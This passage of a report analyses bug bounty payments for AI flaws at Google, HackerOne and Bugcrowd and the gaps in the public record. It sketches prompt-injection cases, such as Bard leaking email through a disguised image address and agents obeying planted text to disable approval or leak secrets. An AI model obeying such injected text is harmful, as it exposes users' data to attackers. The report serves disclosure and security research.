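| Payer | Period | AI findings | All findings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | $55,000 | $11.8 million | 0.5% |
| Google | 2025 | $890,000 | $17.1 million | 5.2% |
| HackerOne's customers | Year to June 2024 | About $480,000 | About $72 million | 0.7% |
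| HackerOne's customers | Year to June 2025 | $2.1 million | $81 million | 2.6% |

Google's share for 2024 is uncertain. The $55,000 in Google's review (2025) covers the whole period since AI rewards began in October 2023, so the share for 2024 alone may have been even lower. Google listed its live event on language models separately, and adding that event's $87,000 would bring the share to 1.2%. However, *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) dates the event to August and September 2023, so much of the money probably belongs to that year.

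Much of the tenfold rise in 2025 came from a single live event on AI that Google held in Tokyo. Without the $400,000 Google paid there, AI's share would have been about 3%.

Google's AI category is also broader than its name suggests. According to TechRadar, the dedicated program focuses on prompt injection, data exfiltration and "rogue behavior", all of which normally involve a model. Live events accept a wider range of flaws. At the 2023 event, Google paid researchers for a server they could slow down and for a badly chosen cryptographic key, because both were in products with new AI features. Some of the 5% may therefore have gone to flaws that didn't involve a model.

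### What HackerOne and Bugcrowd count

HackerOne hosts programs for banks, shops and government departments as well as for Anthropic and GitHub, so its figures cover a much wider range of companies. *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) gives the $2.1 million total for AI flaws. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), programs on the platform paid $16.4 million that same year for two old kinds of access flaw, nearly eight times as much. These were improper access control and insecure direct object references, the kind of flaw that exposed strangers' prompts in Meta AI.

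HackerOne emphasizes the growth in AI reports rather than their number. At the platform's average bounty of $1,090, the $2.1 million paid for AI reports would cover about 1,900 of them, or roughly 2% of the 84,900 valid reports that year. Valid AI reports rose by 210% and the rewards for them by 339%, so the average reward per AI report rose by about 42%.

Prompt injection grew fastest, with 540% more valid reports than the year before. Part of this growth came from more researchers testing AI systems. The share of surveyed researchers who do so rose from 9% to 19%, and more testers will find more flaws even if products are no worse than before.

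The figures for the following year are hard to reconcile with these. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments in the year to June 2026. It also reported that valid AI reports had grown 222% over two years, after earlier reporting growth of 210% for the first of those years. If both growth figures are correct and comparable, valid AI reports grew by only about 4% in the latest year, while valid reports of all kinds grew by about 9%.

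In 2025, HackerOne reported that the number of programs with AI in scope had risen by 270% in one year, to 1,121. But its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that the number had doubled in two years. HackerOne probably changed what it counts. The 2025 figure included programs that had received a valid AI report without listing AI in their scope, which may explain the difference.

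The types of flaw changed too. In 2026, HackerOne's largest published increases were for leaks of system prompts (557% over two years), misinformation (455%) and improper handling of a model's output (264%). Its 2025 list had no category for system prompt leaks, so some of that increase could come from relabeling. What counts as "valid" also depends on each program's rules, and Microsoft and many others normally pay nothing for a system prompt leak.

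HackerOne has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells AI red teaming, in which testers attack a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. Its 2026 page puts the 222% figure directly above a link to that service. This interest may explain why the company leads with growth rates, which look dramatic when the starting number is small, but it doesn't make the figures false.

Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's program and also sells security testing, uses "AI" in a different sense. Its report (Bugcrowd, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of bounty and disclosure programs. The headline findings are that hardware flaws rose 88% and network flaws doubled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Security Flaws Grow with AI Use, New Report Shows*, the report links growth in flaws to programmers who use AI to release software faster. A flaw in a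 router counts toward these totals even if the router contains no AI.

Other widely quoted numbers measure the use of AI as a researcher's tool, not how many flaws are in AI products. Bugcrowd's 2026 survey found that 82% of hackers use AI, according to Digital IT News' *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents.

### Four findings from one Google event

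Google's 2023 live event shows that AI's share can depend heavily on whether one counts flaws or money. Google invited fewer than 20 researchers to test its language-model products. They worked in a Las Vegas hotel suite with Google engineers, who could check the source code when a researcher had an idea. Carta and two colleagues, Joseph Thacker and Justin Gardner, earned $50,000 between them, and the write-up describes four findings.

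Thacker found that Bard, the assistant Google later renamed Gemini, would describe pictures uploaded by other users. When a user uploaded a picture, the browser sent Bard the path under which Google had stored it. Thacker uploaded a picture from one account, then put its path into a request from a second account, and Bard described it. Bard could also read text in pictures, so a photographed bank statement would have been at risk. Thacker copied the path from the first account's traffic, so the test doesn't show how an attacker would learn a stranger's path. The finding is conventional even though a model wrote the description, because the server should have checked who owned the picture before passing it to the model.

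Carta's own finding was in the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage their cloud services. Each query that the browser sent there carried a signature, a code that let the server detect any change to the query. The signature could not cover itself, so the server left signatures out when it checked the rest of the query. Carta could therefore add extra copies of the signature without making the query invalid, and the server checked every copy. The server answered in about a second with ten copies and in 109 seconds with a million, which Carta tried only after Google's staff agreed.

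An attacker could have sent thousands of such queries to slow the service for everyone (a denial-of-service attack), though Carta doubted that this would have brought Google's servers down. The server could prevent such an attack by rejecting any query with more than one signature.

The third finding came when Thacker asked the engineers whether an outsider could forge a signature. One of them checked the code and found that the secret key used to make the signatures was an ordinary sentence written into the program, when it should have been a random string stored elsewhere. The engineers thought an outsider probably couldn't guess it. They debated in front of the researchers whether the question deserved a bounty, and Google paid one.

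The last finding depended on an AI model. In September 2023, Google let Bard read users' Gmail and Drive. Carta and Gardner got Bard to copy the latest email into an image's address, much as Johann Rehberger had done in his attack on the same product. Bard's list of allowed domains included one on which any Google Cloud customer can run a server. Bard would not output an address on that domain, so the researchers disguised the domain's spelling and used a google.com address that redirects to other sites.

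The user types the published prompt, so it shows how an email could leave the account but not how an attacker would get the instructions in. Rehberger, working with Thacker and Kai Greshake, had planted their instructions in a Google Doc.

| Finding | Class | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bard described other users' pictures | Conventional | Not stated |
| Repeated signatures slowed the Cloud console | Conventional | $1,000, plus a $5,000 bonus |
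| The signing key was a sentence in the code | Conventional | $1,000 |
| Bard leaked email through an image | Mixed | $20,000, plus a $1,337 bonus |

The stated rewards total $28,337. The remaining $21,700 or so covers the picture flaw, a third bonus and any findings Carta left out. Only one of the four findings depended on a model, but it accounted for at least 43% of the money. Carta does not describe how Google fixed any of the four.

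### Classifying the main cases

The table sorts the main cases from earlier sections by the same test, which is whether the flaw would remain if ordinary software replaced the model. It gives one reason for each answer. The nine image leaks that Rehberger reported in 2023 and 2024 count as a single case because they worked in the same way.

| Case | Part of the product | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
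| ChatGPT session cache, 2023 | Account | Conventional | The cache stored a private response |
| ChatGPT "wildcard" link | Account | Conventional | Cache and server interpreted one address differently |
| Imperva's scripts in ChatGPT | Account | Conventional | The researcher wrote the "model's" answer by hand |
| Comet logout page | Account | Conventional | A script there gained the browser's special powers |
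| Atlas forum | Account | Conventional | The forum opened links without checking them |
| Genspark answers | Account | Mixed | The model wrote code, and the page ran it |
| Claude in Chrome | Account | Mixed | Claude obeyed an email, and its extension ran the code |
| Installing an attacker's plugin | Connector | Conventional | An attacker could guess the state value |
| AskTheCode | Connector | Conventional | PluginLab issued codes without checking who asked |
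| Charts by Kesem AI | Connector | Conventional | The plugin did not check the redirect address |
| Square's MCP server | Connector | Conventional | Nothing tied consent to one browser |
| AWS API MCP Server | Connector | Conventional | The server accepted other applications' tokens |
| Obot | Connector | Conventional | One of two access checks was wrong |
| Email theft through Zapier | Connector | Mixed | ChatGPT obeyed a web page, and Zapier didn't ask the user |
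| Amazon MQ connector | Connector | Mixed | Planted text gave an address, and the connector sent it a password |
| Image leaks in nine products | Answer | Mixed | The model wrote an address, and the page loaded it |
| Bard email leak | Answer | Mixed | Bard copied an email, and an allowed domain forwarded it |
| EchoLeak | Answer | Mixed | Copilot obeyed an email, and Teams forwarded the data |
| CamoLeak | Answer | Mixed | Copilot spelled out data in images that GitHub had signed |
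| SearchLeak | Answer | Mixed | Copilot obeyed a link, and Bing forwarded the data |
| ChatGPhish | Answer | Mixed | ChatGPT wrote a fake alert, and the page loaded its image |
| False memories in ChatGPT | Answer | Mixed | ChatGPT saved planted text, and the Mac app loaded any image |
| Comment and Control | Agent | Mixed | Agents obeyed strangers' text and could read secret keys |
| Claude's page-fetching tool | Agent | Mixed | Claude obeyed a page, and the tool allowed all its links |
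| HackedGPT | Agent | Mixed | ChatGPT obeyed a summary, and Bing links passed the URL check |
| ShadowLeak | Agent | Mixed | The agent obeyed an email and could open any address |
| ZombieAgent | Agent | Mixed | ChatGPT obeyed an email and could open its ready-made links |
| Copilot Cowork file links | Agent | Mixed | Cowork obeyed a skill, and one kind of message skipped approval |
| Copilot settings file | Agent | Mixed | Copilot obeyed planted text and could turn off approval |
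| Claude Code "find" command | Agent | Mixed | Claude obeyed planted text, and the command check failed |
| Novee's attack on Claude Code | Agent | Mixed | The agent obeyed an issue, and its software published secrets |
| Antigravity | Agent | Mixed | Gemini obeyed a page and could read a blocked file |
| Tenable's attack on Claude Code | Agent | Conventional | The software started an attacker's program by itself |
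| Gemini sandbox files | Other | Conventional | The build process had added internal files |
| Meta AI prompts | Other | Conventional | The server did not check who owned a picture |
| Bard picture descriptions | Other | Conventional | The server did not check who owned a picture |
| Google Cloud console | Other | Conventional | The server checked every repeated signature |
| Google's signing key | Other | Conventional | The key was a sentence in the code |
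| Gemini Pro passphrase | Other | Model-only | The model revealed text it had instructions to hide |

Seventeen of the 39 cases are conventional, 21 are mixed and one is model-only. The share specific to AI is about 3% if only the model-only case counts, and 56% if the mixed cases count too.

These shares describe famous cases, not all flaws. Researchers and journalists prefer new kinds of attack to another missing access check, so conventional flaws are probably much more common in practice than in the table. The shares also depend on which flaws are included and how they are grouped. Counting each of the nine image leaks separately would make the broad share 64%, while adding the flaws in shared connector libraries would lower it.

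Some of the classifications are debatable. In ShadowLeak, the ordinary weakness was that the agent could open any address on the internet, which a research tool arguably has to do. Someone who doesn't consider that a weakness would call the finding model-only. The table omits the apparent leak of medical records that Adam Uzonyi reported to OpenAI because its cause is unknown. If the software had mixed up two users' data, the finding would be conventional.

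### Larger classified datasets

For its 2025 report, HackerOne sorted a much larger set of AI reports into the ten categories of an OWASP list of risks in language-model applications. It used anonymized data from all customer programs active during the year and counted only flaws that customers had accepted. Besides the rise in prompt injection, HackerOne found that reports of sensitive information disclosure had grown by 152%.

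The OWASP categories describe risks but don't record whether a flaw needed a model. A report filed under prompt injection could be mixed or model-only, and one filed under supply chain flaws might involve no model behavior. The categories also overlap, so EchoLeak would fit under prompt injection, insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure. HackerOne doesn't explain in its notes on method how it classified such reports.

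In another classification, more useful for this question, HackerOne labeled 65% of AI reports as security issues, such as prompt injection, model manipulation and exposed endpoints (network addresses through which outsiders can reach a system). It labeled the other 35% as safety issues, such as unethical uses and unreliable output. The safety group is close to the model-only class, so model-only findings may make up about a third of AI reports on HackerOne, compared with one in 39 in the table. HackerOne's wording leaves some doubt about whether the split applies to all AI reports or only to that year's increase.

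A gap that large is plausible because companies pay for many model-only findings privately. For example, a successful report to Anthropic's confidential jailbreak program can count in a platform's totals without becoming a named case.

Microsoft's reward tables also classify flaws, although they list what the company will pay for rather than what researchers have found. The tables for Copilot and for Microsoft's 2026 live event on Microsoft 365 Copilot list the same 14 types of flaw. Twelve of them, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, are much older than chatbots. In each table, the other two are specific to AI and earn as much as cross-site scripting. Microsoft removed a third AI type, "model manipulation", from the Copilot list in September 2025.

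### Old flaws, or new ways to reach them?

One reading of this evidence is that AI companies are mostly repeating old mistakes in new products. Carta took this view after the Google event, writing that most companies seemed to have forgotten "all their basic security principles" in the rush to adopt language models. Flaws in the tools that developers use to build AI applications also support this view. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarizes research on these tools by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems. Langflow had accumulated 18 CVEs, including flaws that let attackers run code without logging in. LiteLLM had an SQL injection flaw that exposed customers' keys for every AI provider they used. Criminals were already exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, which doesn't require tricking a model.

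The other reading is that a model lets attackers reach weaknesses that used to be harmless or inaccessible. Taegh Sokhey, who manages AI security projects at HackerOne, says the broader concern is whether attackers can "use the model as an entry point" to connected systems, according to longform.social. Williams similarly argues in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, on HackerOne's site, that small failures in how systems are connected can have large effects. Both have reason to stress the danger, since HackerOne sells testing for it, but the mixed cases support their view.

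Which reading fits better depends on the part of the product:

| Part of the product | Conventional | Mixed | Model-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Connectors | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Agents | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Most flaws in logins and connectors were of kinds that a web security specialist would have recognized ten years ago. Leaks through assistants' answers and attacks on agents were almost always possible only because the product used a model. Companies are giving assistants more tools and more freedom to act, so the share of serious findings that combine conventional flaws with model behavior will probably grow.

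Mixed findings also don't always fit the idea of an "old flaw". In EchoLeak, the Teams service that forwarded the data was designed to fetch an image from whatever address it received. This became dangerous once Copilot could read a mailbox and write parts of it into such an address. A security review of Teams before Copilot existed could reasonably have approved the service. Microsoft could still stop the leak without changing the model, which makes the weakness look like an ordinary one.

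## What does the public record leave out?

A flaw in an AI product becomes public only if someone finds it, has somewhere to report it and is free to publish it. Few flaws meet all three conditions. OpenAI had rewarded more than 400 reports by spring 2026, but very few public accounts include both how the flaw worked and how much the finder was paid. The accounts of the "wildcard" account takeover and the Atlas forum flaw include both. The flaws that never become public also differ from those that do, so the known cases are a small and skewed sample.

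### Vendors that take no reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and about 40% paid for reports. Only 8% of companies that develop models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning. The public record therefore over-represents the big chat assistants, and a lack of published flaws in a lesser-known product is not evidence that it is secure.

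### Flaws outside the rules

A company with a bounty program decides which flaws are eligible. Piao and colleagues found 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those companies accepted or excluded five types of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
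| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google had more practical objections to jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox wrote that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and that Google found it hard to tell whether two were the same. That difficulty matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

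These exclusions make model-only findings look rarer than they are and make counts of received reports hard to compare. Google's total of more than 140 reports included submissions that its rules excluded, whereas OpenAI told researchers in 2024 to send jailbreaks through a separate form, so they would not appear in its bounty figures.

The public record leaves out findings about problems that the public often encounters. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the vendors, and most of them concerned content safety. A low number of paid jailbreak reports is therefore poor evidence of how often models produce harmful answers.

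### Flaws that somebody already knew about

If five researchers report the same flaw, a vendor normally pays only the first. If its own staff found the flaw earlier, it may pay nobody, as happened with Claude's page-fetching tool and could happen with Antigravity's listed issues. A count of rewards would show one flaw in the first case and none in the second. It also wouldn't show how many people found the flaw independently, which helps indicate whether an attacker could find it too. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* allow but don't require a smaller payment for a duplicate that adds new information.

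Reward counts also leave out flaws that a vendor decides not to fix. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a finder qualifies for a reward only if the report leads to a code or configuration change. Reporting a flaw like the ChatGPT image leak, which OpenAI at first marked "won't fix", would earn nothing under this rule. Payment figures therefore probably undercount the flaws that are hardest to fix, including many prompt injections.

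### Private programs

Piao and colleagues counted ten vendors with private programs, which only invited researchers can enter. The true number may be higher, because Bugcrowd forbids participants from revealing that a private program exists. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* advise people not to join a private program if they intend to publish.

Much of the money for jailbreaks goes through such programs, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The public record therefore understates both how many model-only findings companies accept and how much they pay for them.

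Private programs have covered ordinary flaws as well. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes private HackerOne programs for security vulnerabilities, which would explain how Anthropic could pay Guan $100 months before its public bounty opened. GitHub now pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw reported through its invitation-only program and $10,000 for one reported through its public program (GitHub, 2026). Its published rewards will probably be smaller from now on, even if its total spending stays the same.

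### Who decides what a finder may publish?

The pseudonymous researcher requilence (2025), who mistook invented text for another user's data, had emailed OpenAI to avoid Bugcrowd's terms. The researcher called those terms "essentially a blanket non-disclosure" that stopped researchers from discussing a flaw even after a fix, and contrasted them with Google's approach, which Brown and Jaycox summarize as "we buy bugs, not silence".

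Bugcrowd's terms largely support the complaint. Every submission, including duplicates and rejected reports, is confidential unless the program's owner agrees to publication or sets other rules. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) adds that the owner has no deadline for answering a request to publish, and that a finder cannot appeal a refusal.

Bounty programs do not always forbid disclosure. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure as the default for new public programs and has said it tries to talk owners of public programs out of banning disclosure completely. Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd and later published it. OpenAI's 2024 rules set a target of 90 days for authorizing publication but did not let a finder publish if OpenAI missed that target.

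Google's slogan also needs a qualification, because Google does pay for temporary silence. A finder who publishes before Google has had time to fix the flaw loses the reward. The important difference is that Google doesn't try to control what the finder publishes afterward.

Researchers on Bugcrowd may have to give up a reward to keep the right to publish. Only reports made through the platform can earn a reward, but Bugcrowd tells researchers who want to retain disclosure rights over out-of-scope flaws to contact the affected company directly. In 2023, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements for pay that isn't guaranteed. Published findings are therefore probably less likely to have earned a bounty than findings in general. Bugcrowd also treats payment amounts as confidential, which may be one reason so many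 write-ups do not mention a payment.

HackerOne is more open by default. When the finder or the company asks to publish a resolved report, the report becomes public within 30 days unless the other side objects. A company can choose a stricter setting or turn publication off. Under the default setting, duplicates and rejected reports become public only if both sides agree, so it is harder for a finder to document a rejection than a fix. The public record may therefore make companies' decisions look better than they were.

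The AI companies' own terms also differ:

| Terms | Before a fix | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy of November 2025 | Asks the finder to keep details private | After a fix or mitigation, on a timeline coordinated with OpenAI |
| Anthropic, public bounty, May 2026 | Asks the finder not to reveal even that the flaw exists | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, jailbreak program | Requires secrecy | Only with express consent, even after a fix |
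| Microsoft, November 2026 | Requires secrecy | General description after a fix; attack details 30 days later |

Of these, Microsoft's terms give the finder the clearest right to publish, because no further permission is needed once the flaw is fixed. But Microsoft controls how long the fix takes, and a finder who imposes a deadline forfeits the bounty. The finder requilence waited 45 days for OpenAI before publishing. That is a common limit in coordinated disclosure, but imposing it on Microsoft would have ruled out a reward.

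Some researchers publish their findings outside coordinated disclosure. eSecurity Planet describes one, known as Nightmare Eclipse, who released working attacks and accused Microsoft of mishandling reports and withholding payments.

### Fixes that never receive a CVE

Cloud companies used to disclose flaws they had fixed only if customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). In that post, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. This is presumably why EchoLeak has a CVE, but less severe flaws in Copilot can still go unlisted.

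OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its servers, and its policy covers only flaws that outsiders find. The Atlas browser flaw received a CVE because OpenAI had to distribute a new version of the browser. A flaw like ShadowLeak, which OpenAI could fix on its own servers, would not normally qualify. The CVE program's rules encourage companies to list any flaw that could cause significant harm, but don't require it.

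Comparing companies by their CVEs would therefore penalize Microsoft for being more open than OpenAI. It would also make coding tools installed on users' computers look less secure than chat assistants, because vendors can fix most flaws in a chat assistant without telling anyone.

### Why the famous flaws have names

When a flaw has no CVE, the public often learns of it only if the finder discloses it. TechTarget reported this complaint about cloud services well before chat assistants became common. It found that in one case Microsoft had patched a flaw without notifying Tenable, the security company that reported it, and that Tenable made the matter public.

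Security companies do useful work by publishing such flaws, but they also want customers' attention. Of the 39 cases classified earlier, nine have catchy names, such as EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and ChatGPhish. All nine are mixed findings, and security companies published seven of them.

This publicity makes AI flaws look more novel and dramatic than they usually are. It probably also reduces the number of known payments, because a company that profits from publicity has less reason than an independent researcher who lives on bounties to report a payment of a few hundred dollars.

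### Reports written by AI

In 2026, AI tools made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose a program receives 1,000 reports one year, of which 100 are valid, and 3,000 the next, of which 120 are valid. Reports have tripled and the valid share has fallen from 10% to 4%, but researchers have found only 20% more flaws. Anyone who sees only the increase in reports will badly misjudge how much less secure the product has become.

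AI tools also find real flaws, so counts of valid reports can rise without any change in the product. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says Microsoft credited part of its increase in submissions to AI. ITPro reports that submissions rose notably in the second half of the bounty year, from January to June 2026. Microsoft's wider rules explain only a little over 300 of that year's 1,062 additional eligible reports, so AI could account for much of the rest. Microsoft doesn't publish how many reports it rejected, so its figures don't show how many invalid reports came from AI tools.

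Vendors have responded by changing their programs, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program, which covers software such as the Go programming language and the web framework Angular. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts reports of supply chain vulnerabilities, which could let someone tamper with code before it reaches users, and has promised an update in early 2027.

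The pause in Google's open-source bug bounty program will leave a gap in its open-source figures but hardly affect its total, since the program paid only about 2% of Google's bounties in 2025. The pause should not affect the AI figures either. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google sends flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products to the separate AI program.

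GitHub's changes will have a larger effect on its statistics. From 27 July 2026, it cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw that previously earned at least $20,000 now earns $10,000 in the public program. GitHub also limits researchers without a good record on HackerOne to four initial submissions. A fall in its public reports or payments would therefore be poor evidence that its products had become more secure.

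Press coverage can add to the confusion because "AI vulnerability reports" has two meanings. In the headline of Poireault's article, it means reports written with AI about any product, such as a chatbot's report of a flaw in Go. HackerOne's figures for AI vulnerabilities count flaws in AI systems, whoever found them. A flaw that a person finds in Gemini would fit only this second meaning. The connector flaws that Alt Security found with its AI tool fit both.

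Some AI-found flaws never enter bounty statistics. OpenAI reports flaws in other organizations' software but generally doesn't take part in their bounty programs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected partners search for flaws with its Mythos model. Quartz (2026) reports that partners had to keep their findings inside the project until Anthropic relaxed the rule in May 2026. Bounty figures can therefore exaggerate how many AI-written reports are worthless, since some of the best AI-assisted work happens elsewhere.

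### Figures that would allow a comparison

To make the record comparable across companies and years, each vendor would have to publish the following every year:

- The number of reports received, accepted as valid and rewarded, with flaws in AI products listed separately.
- The number of reports closed as out of scope, duplicate, already known to staff or impossible to reproduce.
- The total and median rewards for conventional, mixed and model-only findings.
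- The same figures for private programs and live events.
- The number of flaws fixed without a CVE, including those that staff found.
- The dates of any changes to scope, reward amounts or submission limits.
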